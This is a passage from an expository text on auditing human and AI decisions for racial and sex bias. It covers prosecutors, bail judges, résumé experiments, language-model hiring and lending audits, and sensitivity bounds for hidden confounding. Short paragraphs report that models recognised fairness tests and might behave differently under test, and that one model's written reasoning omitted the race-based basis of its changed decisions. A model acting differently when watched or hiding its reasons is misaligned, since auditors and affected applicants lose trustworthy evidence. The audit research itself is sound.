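They tested this on simulated data in which police are 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to arrest a black person than a white person who behaves the same way, and police reports exaggerate black suspects' conduct. When the analysis used race, criminal history and the police report, it estimated the prosecutors' bias accurately, however discriminatory the arrests were. Without the report, the estimates were too low, because arrested black people were less likely than arrested white people to have been dealing drugs, and the reports partly reflected this.

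The formula for a missing column gives the size of the error. With the middle setting for discrimination in arrests, about 48 per cent of arrested black people and 58 per cent of arrested white people have an incriminating report. Such a report raises the chance of a charge by 20 percentage points, so the bias is 0.2 × −0.10, or −2 percentage points, against a true effect of 20 to 40. This bias is small, but with 100,000 people in each simulated dataset, it was enough that intervals meant to contain the true effect 95 per cent of the time did so only 1 to 30 per cent of the time across the settings.

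Gaebler and colleagues also studied real felony arrests from 2013 to 2019 in a large American county. Their comparison by race used 25,918 cases, and their comparison by sex used 34,871. They adjusted for criminal history, the alleged offences, the place and time, weapons and other details of the case.

| | Raw charging rates | Raw gap | Adjusted gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white suspects | 51% and 50% | +1 point | −0.8 points | −1.8 to +0.2 |
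| Male and female suspects | 51% and 45% | +6 points | +2.5 points | +1.4 to +3.7 |

If subset ignorability holds, prosecutors' perception of race had almost no effect on charging, and they charged men slightly more often than similar women. The assumption probably doesn't hold exactly, because the data lack things such as forensic evidence. Gaebler and colleagues therefore asked how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to reverse the sign of each estimate. They measured a confounder's strength by how much of the remaining variation in race or sex, and in charging, it would explain, and compared it with the covariates in their data. A confounder as strong as criminal history could not reverse either sign, but one as strong as the alleged offences, or the district where the incident took place, could reverse the estimate for race and might reverse the one for sex.

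Because the interval around −0.8 already includes zero, whether a confounder could reverse the sign matters less than whether one could be hiding a large effect. In the most extreme case they considered, a confounder as strong as all the covariates other than the alleged offences could bring the racial gap to more than 13 points. I find it hard to think of a single fact missing from the records that would matter so much, especially since their model already predicts charges well. Still, I think the result is better evidence against a very large racial effect than evidence of no effect.

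Even if race had no effect on charging decisions, it could still have affected the arrests. In the data's 1,637 cases of alleged drug possession, prosecutors charged black and white suspects at almost the same rate. But 62 per cent of the people they charged were black, far above the black share of the county's population. Gaebler and colleagues point out that these prosecutions impose an unjustified burden on black residents if the community doesn't want them, even if no prosecutor acts from prejudice.

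### The dispute over subset ignorability

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, answered that subset ignorability holds only on a "knife-edge". In the example of stops and force, suppose that chance alone decides the race of the person in each encounter. Officers stop everyone for assault but stop only black people for jaywalking. Black people's stops are then a mixture of assaults and jaywalking, while white people's stops are a mixture of assaults and whatever officers stop only white people for. Subset ignorability requires these mixtures to have the same average potential for force.

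In one example, out of every seven potential stops, two involve assault, four involve jaywalking and one is a stop that only a white person would face. If the civilians were black, officers would use force in 100 per cent of the assault encounters, 75 per cent of the jaywalking encounters and 50 per cent of the remaining encounters.

Black people's stops: (2 × 100 + 4 × 75) / 6 = 83 per cent

White people's stops: (2 × 100 + 1 × 50) / 3 = 83 per cent

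The condition holds only because the numbers were chosen to satisfy it. If officers used force in 60 per cent of the jaywalking stops, the first average would fall to 73 per cent and the comparison would be biased. If officers never stop anyone only for being white, the condition requires them to use force as often against jaywalkers as against people committing assault. If the encounters also differ from the start, the bias from missing variables must exactly cancel the bias from selection.

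The "knife-edge" objection is strong against studying force with stop records, but it is too broad as a general complaint. Any exact independence, including ordinary unconfoundedness outside an experiment, is a knife-edge case among all possible numerical values, so the question is whether there is a reason to expect it. There is a good reason when a prosecutor decides from a file and the auditor has the same file, and it doesn't depend on effects happening to cancel. Knox and colleagues themselves list this among the cases in which the condition holds, since unrecorded factors may affect who gets into the data as long as they don't also affect the later decision. They find the condition implausible for force, because the officer whose suspicion led to the stop also decides whether to use force. Gaebler and colleagues also describe force by a single officer as a hard case.

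So the two sides disagree less than their papers suggest, because they mostly answer different questions. In the example with 1,000 people in each group, the possible answers are:

| Question | Black minus white |
|---|---|
| How often do officers use force on the people they stop? | −12.5 points |
| How often do they use force on the people they see? | +4 points |
| How much force did stopped black people face because of their race, counting the stop? | +10 points |
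| Once officers have stopped someone in a serious situation, how does race change the use of force? | +15 points |

Knox and colleagues want to estimate the quantities in the second and third rows, which include discrimination in stopping. The last row is a second-stage effect of the kind that Gaebler and colleagues study. An auditor can estimate it from stop records that include the seriousness of each situation, but only for serious situations, because officers stopped no white people for minor ones and overlap fails there. An auditor whose records lack that information would publish the first row, which has no causal interpretation in this example.

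The direction of the error also depends on which effect the audit is estimating. Suppose people resist unjustified stops, so that racial stops lead to force more often than justified ones. Comparing rates of force per stop would then exaggerate how much race affects officers once they have made a stop. It would still understate the effect that includes race's influence on the decision to stop someone, because the bias term in that formula is negative whenever officers make racial stops and use any force on white people.

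Every audit question leaves out some decisions. Gaebler and colleagues note that a process has no natural first step, since an officer who sees a person on the street may be patrolling that street because of who lives there. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their approach also leaves out decisions to send more officers to some neighbourhoods. If police see 2,000 black people for every 1,000 white people because of where they patrol, a rate per person seen won't reveal that disparity.

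### Unrecorded reasons behind past decisions

Records of outcomes are selective too, because they show what defendants do after release only for those whom a judge releases. As in the earlier court examples, D = 1 means detention and Y = 1 means a new crime. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 defendants with identical files. In each group, half the defendants show a warning sign in court, such as threatening a witness, that nobody writes down. If released, 60 per cent of those with the sign and 20 per cent of those without it would commit a new crime. The overall risk is therefore 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40 per cent in both groups.

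Judges notice the sign in group 1 and act on it, but they overlook it in group 0.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Released, without the sign | 250 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Released, with the sign | 250 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| New crimes by those without the sign | 50 | 90 |
| New crimes by those with the sign | 150 | 30 |
| Rate of new crimes among the released | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 500 (24%) |

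A risk score that uses only the files will give every defendant the same number, which should be 40 per cent. An auditor who checks this score against the released defendants will find it accurate for group 0 but 16 points too high for group 1, and will call it biased against group 1. Lowering group 1's score to 24 per cent would make it look fair in the audit but understate the group's true risk by 16 points. A court that trusted the lowered score would release people from group 1 in the belief that they were much safer than they are.

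Decision unconfoundedness holds in group 0, where release does not depend on the sign. It fails in group 1, where 56 per cent of detained defendants would have committed new crimes if released, compared with 24 per cent of those who were released. Recording the sign would solve the problem. In both groups, 20 per cent of released defendants without the sign reoffend, as do 60 per cent of those with it, and averaging these rates over the whole group gives 40 per cent. But recording the sign would not be enough if judges had detained everyone who had it, because the data would contain no outcomes for such people in group 1.

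An audit of the judges would go wrong in the opposite direction. The judges detained half of each group, and all the files look alike, so an auditor who assumes decision unconfoundedness will incorrectly estimate that they detained half of the would-be offenders and half of the harmless people in each group.

| Judges detained | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who would commit a new crime if released | 200 of 400 (50%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |
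| Of those who would not | 300 of 600 (50%) | 220 of 600 (37%) |

These decisions violate counterfactual equalized odds by a wide margin, and harmless people in group 0 have a legitimate grievance. An auditor relying on the same records would wrongly find the score unfair and the judges' decisions fair.

*Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) describes both kinds of error in the allocation of scarce help, such as medicines or housing. If one group has greater needs that nobody recorded, equal treatment rates can hide unfairness, and unequal rates can be fair. One example in the paper is the allocation of Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, for which doctors may choose patients for reasons that don't appear in the data.

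Even when the records include every reason for a decision, testing a model only on cases that got the same decision can mislead. Coston and colleagues give the example of hotline calls about adults with a history of abuse. Staff are more likely to investigate these calls, and the county has more information about the families, so a model may distinguish high from low risk better among these calls than among those that staff don't investigate. A test on uninvestigated calls would underestimate the model's performance, and more so for a group whose files include such histories more often. Adjustment can correct this because the histories are on record, but it can't correct for a warning sign that only the decision-maker saw.

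Byun and colleagues offer a partial solution when a treatment is new. Before Paxlovid came on the market, no patient received it, so the older records show the untreated risk for all types of patient, not just those whom doctors later chose to leave untreated. This works only if that risk stayed the same when the drug arrived. The court equivalent would be a period in which judges released everybody. Records from that period would show a 40 per cent risk in both groups and clear the score of bias. But an auditor still couldn't tell from them which of the people detained later would have offended if released, so the audit of the judges would remain unsettled.

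## Audits that use randomisation, from résumés to language models

An auditor who can randomise part of a process, instead of relying on old records, can rule out some hidden confounders by design. Which confounders the audit rules out depends on what is randomised. Sometimes an institution provides the randomness unintentionally, as when a court's rota decides which judge hears a case.

| What chance decides | What this secures | What the auditor still has to assume or estimate |
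|---|---|---|
| The name on a résumé or prompt | Attribute unconfoundedness for the effect of the name | That the name conveys race or sex and little else |
| Whether a judge sees a risk score | A fair comparison of decisions with and without the score | Decision unconfoundedness, to learn which kinds of defendant the judge detained |
| Which judge hears a case | Judges who see similar defendants | How many defendants would offend if a judge released everybody |

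### Random names on résumés

In early audits of employers, researchers sent pairs of actors, one black and one white, to job interviews after training them to behave alike. Employers could still notice differences between the two, and the actors knew what the study was about. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), sent invented résumés instead. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually with two stronger and two weaker résumés for each. At each quality level, they randomly assigned a distinctively black name to one résumé and a distinctively white name to the other. They chose the names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped any that people in Chicago didn't link with the expected race.

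| Share of résumés that led to a callback | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,870 résumés | 9.65% | 6.45% |
| Stronger résumés | 10.79% | 6.70% |
| Weaker résumés | 8.50% | 6.19% |

The gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the effect of eight more years of work experience. A stronger résumé helped applicants with white names by 2.3 points and applicants with black names by only half a point, and that half-point gain could be due to chance.

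Because the names were assigned at random, attribute unconfoundedness holds if A stands for the name. Unrecorded differences between the résumés or employers could explain the gap only by chance, so the gap is an effect of the names. But employers may have inferred more than race from the names, such as social background. Among Massachusetts babies with the experiment's black names, about 61 per cent of the girls and 67 per cent of the boys had mothers who had finished high school, compared with about 92 per cent for the white names.

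Bertrand and Mullainathan reasoned that if employers cared about class, then within each race and sex, names given more often by better-educated mothers should get more callbacks. The correlation was negative in all four groups, though never statistically significant. This is weak evidence against a class explanation, since each group had only about nine names and the comparison can't detect employers who associate every black name with poverty. Their evidence from addresses is more persuasive. If employers took black names as a sign of poverty, a good address should have helped those applicants most. A better neighbourhood did raise callbacks, but no more for black names than for white ones.

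Some employers presumably never noticed the name. If one in five didn't, the average effect among the rest would be 4 percentage points, so the experiment may understate the effect of perceived race. It also measures callbacks, not jobs or wages.

The résumé audit also can't show which employers discriminated. Employers called back more applicants with white names for 8.4 per cent of the advertisements and more with black names for 3.5 per cent. But the résumés sent to each employer differed in content as well as name, because an employer would notice the same résumé twice, so a difference in callbacks could reflect either.

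### Asking a language model twice

An auditor can submit the same résumé to a large language model twice, once under each name, and observe both decisions, D(0) and D(1). Neither potential outcome is missing, so confounding cannot bias the estimate of the name's direct influence.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, built 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for about 6,000 real American job postings, with each pair differing only in name. They asked 14 models to accept or reject each candidate. GPT-3.5-turbo, released by OpenAI in 2023, accepted only the candidate with the white name in 953 pairs and only the one with the black name in 443. The average effect is the difference between these counts divided by the number of pairs, or 2.1 percentage points. The counts also show how many decisions changed in each direction, which no experiment on employers can do.

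Some of those changes may have little to do with race. A model's answer might depend on one particular name, so the auditor also needs to know how often it changes between two white names. Many models also give different answers to an identical prompt. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which a clinical system changed its action in 8.7 per cent of unchanged reruns, and in 17.9 per cent of the reruns that called for caution with controlled drugs. They call the rate of change between identical runs the noise floor. If a model's decision changes in 9 per cent of name swaps and 9 per cent of identical reruns, the individual changes are not evidence of bias.

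### Why the audits disagree

Gao and colleagues found that the direction of the gap had reversed since 2023. These five of the 14 models in their table show the range.

| Model and release date | Callback rate, white minus black names |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | +2.1 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | −0.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | −3.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, November 2024 | −0.2 points (could be chance) |
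| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | −0.1 points (could be chance) |

Every model from 2024 or later either favoured black names or had no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias first overshot and then improved. That may be right, but they tested only one model from 2023, and the comparison can't separate the effect of those efforts from that of other changes between releases.

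For comparison, they report that a field experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, which sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white names within the same employer. Most of the newer models' gaps are smaller.

Realistic detail can make the gaps much larger. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with real résumés, short prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, and found almost no gap. They then added Meta's name, location and published culture statement to the prompts. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for black candidates at rates 6 to 9 percentage points higher than for white candidates with the same résumé. Deleting the statement's phrases about diversity made little difference.

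Small changes to the question mattered too. The gap disappeared when Karvonen and Marks asked for reasoning before the answer, but returned when they also told the models to accept only the top tenth of candidates. Across all their tests, the largest gaps were about 12 points, always in favour of black or female candidates. Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed these gaps. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex on 63 résumés, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

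A newer audit by Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less disparity between groups. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and another group remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the models' shortlisting rates for black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval extending no further than half a point in either direction. Being listed first out of four candidates improved a candidate's ranking by about as much as the largest effect of race or sex.

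These results don't contradict Karvonen and Marks, because Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts and different models, but they make it risky to assume that a 12-point gap in last year's models persists in this year's. Vohra and Ravikiran's sample is also narrow, since it was built from only 12 applications in each field.

One side experiment shows how confounding can return even when the auditor controls everything. The researchers reworded the instructions for a subset of the hiring requests, and black names scored 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. But in that subset, the black names happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. Controlling the names secures unconfoundedness only if every group's names appear on the same applications, or if names are assigned to applications at random.

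A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names and asked what the request was for. The models' answers described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. The models also ranked these candidates equal every time, but that is the sensible answer for identical files, so it doesn't show whether the models have hidden preferences. To get round this, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed applications of different quality, and only 2 per cent of the models' open answers then mentioned a fairness test.

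In lending, Bowen, Stein and colleagues' *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025) found a sizeable gap in the opposite direction. The audit used real mortgage applications and signalled race either by stating it or through names and locations. Several generations of models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, especially on riskier loans. Slides from the same project, Bowen, Price and colleagues' *Understanding LLM behavior in regulated financial tasks*, give an approval rate 8.5 percentage points lower for black applicants with GPT-4 Turbo in a sample of 6,000, about twice the effect of lowering the credit score by one standard deviation. Simple changes to the prompt greatly reduced the disparities, but Karvonen and Marks found such instructions unreliable once they added company details.

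Part of the disagreement probably comes from how auditors signal race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two smaller models. They signalled race in four ways: a first name, African American dialect, an earlier conversation, or a plain statement of the user's race. In eight of the nine combinations of model and advice type, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured. About a third of the time, an auditor who used a single cue would have reached a different conclusion from the one most cues supported.

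Names turned out to be a weak signal of race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified black users 99 per cent of the time when their race was stated, but only 9 to 36 per cent of the time from a name, depending on the list of names. So a name swap may change a model's decision very little because the model often fails to identify race from the name. Changing the dialect also changes the wording of the request, so a change in the advice may come from the grammar. Even an auditor who randomises each cue perfectly may therefore not know how much of its effect comes from perceived race.

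An audit that finds no bias may also have been too imprecise to detect it. Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models on patients in pain, and none of 1,386 comparisons by race and sex was significant after correction. For pain ratings, they could rule out differences larger than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. For strong painkillers, the first of their two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, so it is weak evidence that the models prescribe equally. The choice of model and settings affected responses far more than the patient's identity did. The same white male patients got the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 per cent of responses, depending on the configuration.

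### What a name swap leaves unchanged

A model can give the same answer when the applicant's name is swapped and still fail counterfactual fairness. Swapping the name leaves the school, job history and credit score unchanged, even if these would have been different had the applicant belonged to the other group. A model that ignores names and approves everyone with a credit score of at least 640 will pass every name-swap test. But it will refuse the applicant in the earlier loan example who scored 610 and would have scored 650 in the other group.

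Rahmattalabi and Xiang describe this drawback of a late starting point, but starting late also makes the test practical. The auditor doesn't need a causal model or a guess about what score the applicant would have had if they had lived as a member of another group.

A model that fails the swap test can still be counterfactually fair. The car insurer's fair prediction was 100X − 200A, which subtracts the effect of race on the choice of car. Changing only the recorded race from 0 to 1 lowers the prediction by 200 dollars, so it would fail the test because of the correction that makes it fair.

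A model that passes a name-swap test may still react to race, because other details can reveal it. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their résumés and added one line about an alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically black colleges, or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the historically black colleges. Because the colleges may differ in prestige as well as racial make-up, Karvonen and Marks tried to isolate the effect of race. They used a separate set of texts to find the pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguishes black from white people, then neutralised it. The gap between the colleges shrank, which suggests that much of it came from race.

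### Giving a judge a risk score at random

None of these experiments can show whether a decision-maker refuses loans to people who would have repaid, or detains people who would have stayed out of trouble. To find that out, the auditor needs potential outcomes under different decisions. Courts won't detain people at random, but they may let researchers randomise the advice that a judge gets.

Imai, Jiang and three colleagues ran an experiment on algorithmic advice to a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, and analysed the first results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores based on a defendant's age and criminal history but not on race or sex. Court staff calculated the scores for every case and gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. Let Z = 1 if the judge saw the scores. The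 judge then released the defendant on a signed promise to return to court, or demanded a smaller or larger cash bail.

Randomising Z makes the two sets of cases comparable, so any systematic difference between them is an effect of the scores. The judge accepted a signature at almost the same rate with the scores (705 of 948 cases) as without them (705 of 943).

To find out whether the scores made decisions fairer, the team used principal fairness, which compares defendants who share the same potential outcomes. This took three assumptions that the even and odd numbers could not guarantee:

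- The scores affect a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This is plausible, since defendants may not know whether the judge saw them.
- Stricter decisions never cause crime. This could fail if raising bail money leaves someone desperate.
- Decision unconfoundedness holds given the recorded facts and whether the judge saw the scores.

The first two are enough to learn the direction of one effect. Treat the decision as a simple choice between release and detention. Detention then changes the outcome only for preventable cases, meaning people who would offend if released but not if detained. So

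P(Y = 1 | Z = 0) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) = P(preventable) × (increase in their detention rate due to the scores)

In the records, 28.0 per cent of defendants committed a new crime when the judge had no scores and 27.3 per cent when the judge had them. This fall of 0.7 points could easily be chance, but taken at face value it means that the scores led the judge to detain more of the preventable cases. If these cases make up 10 per cent of defendants, their detention rate rose by about 7 points, and if they make up 20 per cent, by about 3.5. Finding their true share requires the third assumption.

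That assumption is the doubtful one, because the judge had information that the researchers did not. The judge read a police officer's sworn account of each arrest and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job, family and time in the area. If a steady job makes a judge more lenient and a defendant less likely to offend, it is a hidden confounder, and randomising the scores does not remove it.

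Under all three assumptions, the team estimated that the judge was already more likely to demand cash from men than from women in the same stratum, and that the scores widened this gap. The increase was clearest for violent crime. Among men, the scores had no significant effect on the gap between white and non-white defendants. The finding about sex is tentative because the data were preliminary and, of the 1,891 cases, only 400 involved women and only 109 led to a new violent crime. The finding about race concerns only the effect of the scores. If the judge was already treating non-white men more harshly, the decisions would still have been unfair with the gap unchanged.

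### Judges who differ in how many people they release

The economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull avoided assuming decision unconfoundedness in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022). In New York City, rotating schedules assign bail judges almost at random to cases in the same court at the same time. The judges therefore see similar defendants, but they release different shares of them.

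Write m₀(a) for the share of group a who would offend if released. With D = 0 for release, the release rates among those who would offend and those who wouldn't are

Would offend: P(D = 0, Y = 1 | A = a) / m₀(a)

Would not offend: P(D = 0, Y = 0 | A = a) / [1 − m₀(a)]

The records contain both numerators, because courts see how released people behave. Only m₀(a) is missing, so the auditor needs one number for each group instead of an outcome for every detained person.

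We can apply this to the judges who noticed an unrecorded warning sign in group 1 but overlooked it in group 0. They released 500 of the 1,000 people in each group, and 200 of those released in group 0 and 120 in group 1 committed new crimes. If the auditor knows that m₀, the share who would offend if released, is 40 per cent in both groups, the release rates among would-be offenders are 200/400 = 50 per cent in group 0 and 120/400 = 30 per cent in group 1. Among everyone else they are 300/600 = 50 per cent and 380/600 = 63 per cent. These are the true rates, regardless of what the judges saw.

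A judge who released everybody would reveal m₀ directly. No judge does, so Arnold, Dobbie and Hull extrapolate from the most lenient judges. Suppose three judges each see 1,000 people from group 1, half of them with the warning sign. As before, 60 per cent of people with the sign and 20 per cent of the rest would offend.

| Share released | Released without the sign | Released with the sign | Offenders among those released |
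|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 24% |
| 70% | 480 | 220 | 33% |
| 90% | 495 | 405 | 38% |

A straight line through the last two rows gives about 41 per cent at full release, close to the true 40. Without the most lenient judge, a line through the first two rows would give 45 per cent. The method therefore works best where some judges release nearly everyone. It also assumes that judges affect defendants' behaviour only by releasing or detaining them. This assumption could fail if some judges impose stricter conditions on the people they release.

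Arnold, Dobbie and Hull counted both new crimes and missed court dates as misconduct. They compared the release rates of white and black defendants separately among those who would commit misconduct if released and those who would not, then averaged the two gaps, weighting each by that group's share of defendants. By this measure, about two thirds of the difference in release rates between white and black defendants in New York City was due to unequal treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct. The rest came from differences in how likely the groups were to offend or miss court.

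The average can be zero even when decisions violate counterfactual equalized odds. In the example with the warning sign, judges release would-be offenders 20 percentage points more often in group 0 and harmless people 13 points less often. If 40 per cent of people are would-be offenders and 60 per cent are harmless, the two gaps cancel. Reporting each gap separately avoids this problem.

The New York estimate isn't an effect of perceived race, because the design doesn't randomise race or its signals. Suppose a judge never considers race but detains people who have no fixed address, although having an address makes no difference to misconduct. If black defendants more often lack an address, this judge's decisions add to the measured disparity, even though a test that changed only the race in the file would show no effect of race on them.

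## Bounds and sensitivity analysis for hidden confounding

Most auditors can't rely on a coin toss or a judges' rota. They have old records and good reason to think the records omit something relevant. They can still work out which conclusions the records rule out, in two ways. One is to put no limit on hidden confounding and calculate every answer the missing values allow. The other, sensitivity analysis, limits how strong the confounding can be, then relaxes the limit to see how far the answer moves. Both give a range instead of a single number, which statisticians call partial identification. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) cites work by Charles Manski and James Robins around 1990 for ranges that put no limit on confounding, and Paul Rosenbaum's 1987 model for ranges that do.

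Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from group 1, all with identical files, and approves half. Of the 500 borrowers, 400 repay. If none of the 500 refused applicants would have repaid, then 400 of the 1,000 are creditworthy. If all of them would have, 900 are. So the share who would repay if approved lies between 40 and 90 per cent:

P(D = 1, Y = 1) ≤ P(Y(1) = 1) ≤ P(D = 1, Y = 1) + P(D = 0)

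The range is as wide as the share of people whose outcome is missing, and a larger sample doesn't narrow it. Under decision unconfoundedness, the answer would be exactly 80 per cent.

A range this wide can still refute a manager's claim that only 30 per cent of these applicants are creditworthy. But this approach can never establish that an applicant's perceived race affects decisions. We observe only one of each applicant's two potential decisions, so the range for E[D(1) − D(0)] is always 100 points wide and always includes zero. In the collateral example, the officer approved 64 of 100 applicants from one group and 52 of 100 from the other, so the effect of belonging to group 1 could be anywhere from −56 to +44 points.

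### Limiting how strong the confounding can be

In the 1950s, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues asked how strongly an unrecorded trait would have to be associated with both smoking and lung cancer to explain the link between them. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes a common modern version, in which a number Γ limits the ratio between the odds of treatment for two people with the same recorded covariates. The odds are the probability of treatment divided by one minus that probability. Setting Γ = 1 is equivalent to assuming unconfoundedness. With Γ = 2, one applicant might have a 50 per cent chance of approval and another with the same file a 67 per cent chance, because of an unrecorded trait.

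The worst case is a lender who senses, to the extent that Γ allows, who would repay. Write r₁ for the repayment rate among approved applicants and r₀ for the rate at which refused applicants would have repaid. The limit then becomes

(1/Γ) · r₁/(1 − r₁) ≤ r₀/(1 − r₀) ≤ Γ · r₁/(1 − r₁)

Here r₁ is 80 per cent, or odds of 4. With Γ = 2, the refused applicants' odds of repaying lie between 2 and 8, so between 67 and 89 per cent of them would have repaid.

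Suppose the lender also receives 1,000 applications from group 0 with the same files, approves 400, and sees 320 repay. Counterfactual equalized odds requires the lender to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group. The table shows what that share could be.

| Γ | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unconfoundedness) | 40% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 38.4–42.3% | 48.3–52.4% |
| 2 | 37.5–44.4% | 47.4–54.5% |
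| 3 | 36.6–48.3% | 46.4–58.3% |
| No limit | 34.8–100% | 44.4–100% |

The two ranges begin to overlap at a Γ of about 2.6. Above that, the records are no longer enough to tell which group's creditworthy applicants had the better chance. *Causal inference with ordinal outcomes* (2026) summarises an analysis by its tipping point, the largest Γ at which the range still excludes the value that would overturn the finding.

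The tipping point depends on the analyst's other assumptions. For the ranges to meet at 2.6, the lender's unrecorded impressions would have to lead it to favour people who repay in group 0 and people who default in group 1. If the analyst assumes that these impressions never make the lender worse at choosing borrowers, the tipping point rises to 3.5.

An analyst can also assume that the confounding affects only a limited share of people. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) allows any amount of confounding within a fixed share of the population and none outside it. If that share is a tenth of group 1's applicants, and nobody knows which tenth, its formulas imply that between 72 and 90 per cent of the group would repay. The upper bound is the same as with no limit, because the affected tenth could consist of the 100 borrowers who defaulted.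 This assumption makes sense when, for example, officers met only a few of the applicants in person.

### Who received Paxlovid

Byun and colleagues audit past treatment decisions by asking what share of the patients who would die without a drug received it, P(D = 1 | Y(0) = 1). Records from before the drug existed give the untreated risk. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die untreated, and doctors treat 50. At most ten of those treated would have lived anyway, so doctors treated between 40 and 50 of the 90 who would have died. The share is therefore between 44 and 56 per cent, however the doctors chose whom to treat. Byun and colleagues calculate this range for each type of patient and then average, which gives a narrower range than ignoring the covariates.

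The method works only if the bad outcome is fairly common. If only one patient in 100 would die and doctors treat 20, that patient may or may not be among the 20, so the range runs from 0 to 100 per cent. The same problem arose with Paxlovid, because few of the COVID-19 outpatients would have died. Data on about 7.1 million confirmed infections from 76 American centres couldn't narrow the range.

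Byun and colleagues therefore added a limit, γ, on the ratio between two treatment probabilities, for patients who would die untreated and for patients with the same records who would survive. It is a ratio of probabilities, so its values aren't comparable with those of Γ, which is a ratio of odds. For patients with a treatment rate of p and an untreated risk of r, the range is

p / [r + γ(1 − r)] ≤ P(D = 1 | Y(0) = 1, X) ≤ p / [r + (1 − r)/γ]

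When r is close to zero, this runs from roughly p/γ to pγ.

With this limit, they found that among patients who would die untreated, Black patients received Paxlovid less often than white patients for any γ up to 1.11, and less often than Asian patients for any γ up to 1.21. When deaths are rare, the ranges for two groups meet roughly where γ² equals the ratio of their treatment rates. A tipping point of 1.11 therefore corresponds to a treatment rate at least 23 per cent higher for white patients than for Black patients. As in the lending example, the worst case is rather contrived, because doctors would have to use unrecorded information to favour the Black patients most at risk of dying and pass over the white patients most at risk.

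To judge whether 1.11 is large, Byun and colleagues compared it with the influence of diabetes, a well-known risk factor for severe COVID-19. Among patients whose other recorded characteristics were the same, having diabetes changed the probability of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09. A hidden confounder that influences treatment no more than diabetes does therefore can't explain either gap. But the margin is small for the gap between Black and white patients, which a slightly stronger confounder could explain in the worst case.

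### Comparing hidden factors with recorded ones

Researchers call this kind of comparison benchmarking or calibration. They leave a recorded covariate out of the analysis and calculate how much confounding its omission would cause. Gaebler and colleagues did something similar when they compared possible hidden confounders with suspects' criminal history. Benchmarking is the usual way to decide which values of Γ are plausible, but it can mislead in several ways.

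McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, warn that analysts can abuse their choice of which covariates to leave out, since a comparison with weak covariates makes any finding look robust. Byun and colleagues had a good medical reason to choose diabetes, but a comparison with age or place of treatment might have set a higher standard.

Leaving out one covariate at a time can also make strong covariates look weak. Suppose a bank records both an applicant's salary and the monthly deposits into their account. Removing either one barely changes the estimate, because the other carries nearly the same information, but removing both might change it a lot. McClean and colleagues suggest also leaving out groups of related covariates.

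The benchmark is an estimate, and most analysts ignore its margin of error. McClean and colleagues point out that accounting for this error can make a finding look either more or less robust. They limit hidden confounding to at most Γ times the strength of the measured confounding. A tipping point of 2 then means that hidden factors would have to matter twice as much as the chosen covariates to overturn the finding. This makes the tipping point easier to interpret, but analysts still have to choose the covariates.

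*Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) stresses that even careful benchmarks imply no limit on the actual confounder unless the analyst makes a strong assumption that it resembles the recorded covariates. One can argue that hidden factors tend to be weaker than recorded ones because institutions record what matters to them. This argument seems reasonable for a bank's files but is much less convincing for the child welfare hotline, since a caller's tone of voice resembles nothing in the county's database.

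Benchmarks are more useful for exposing weak findings. In data on the release of a new software feature, *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) found that recorded covariates had far more influence than a hidden factor would need in order to reduce the estimated effect to zero. A hidden factor with similar influence was therefore plausible. Such a factor might still bias the estimate only slightly, because the bias also depends on how closely its influence on the treatment lines up with its influence on the outcome.

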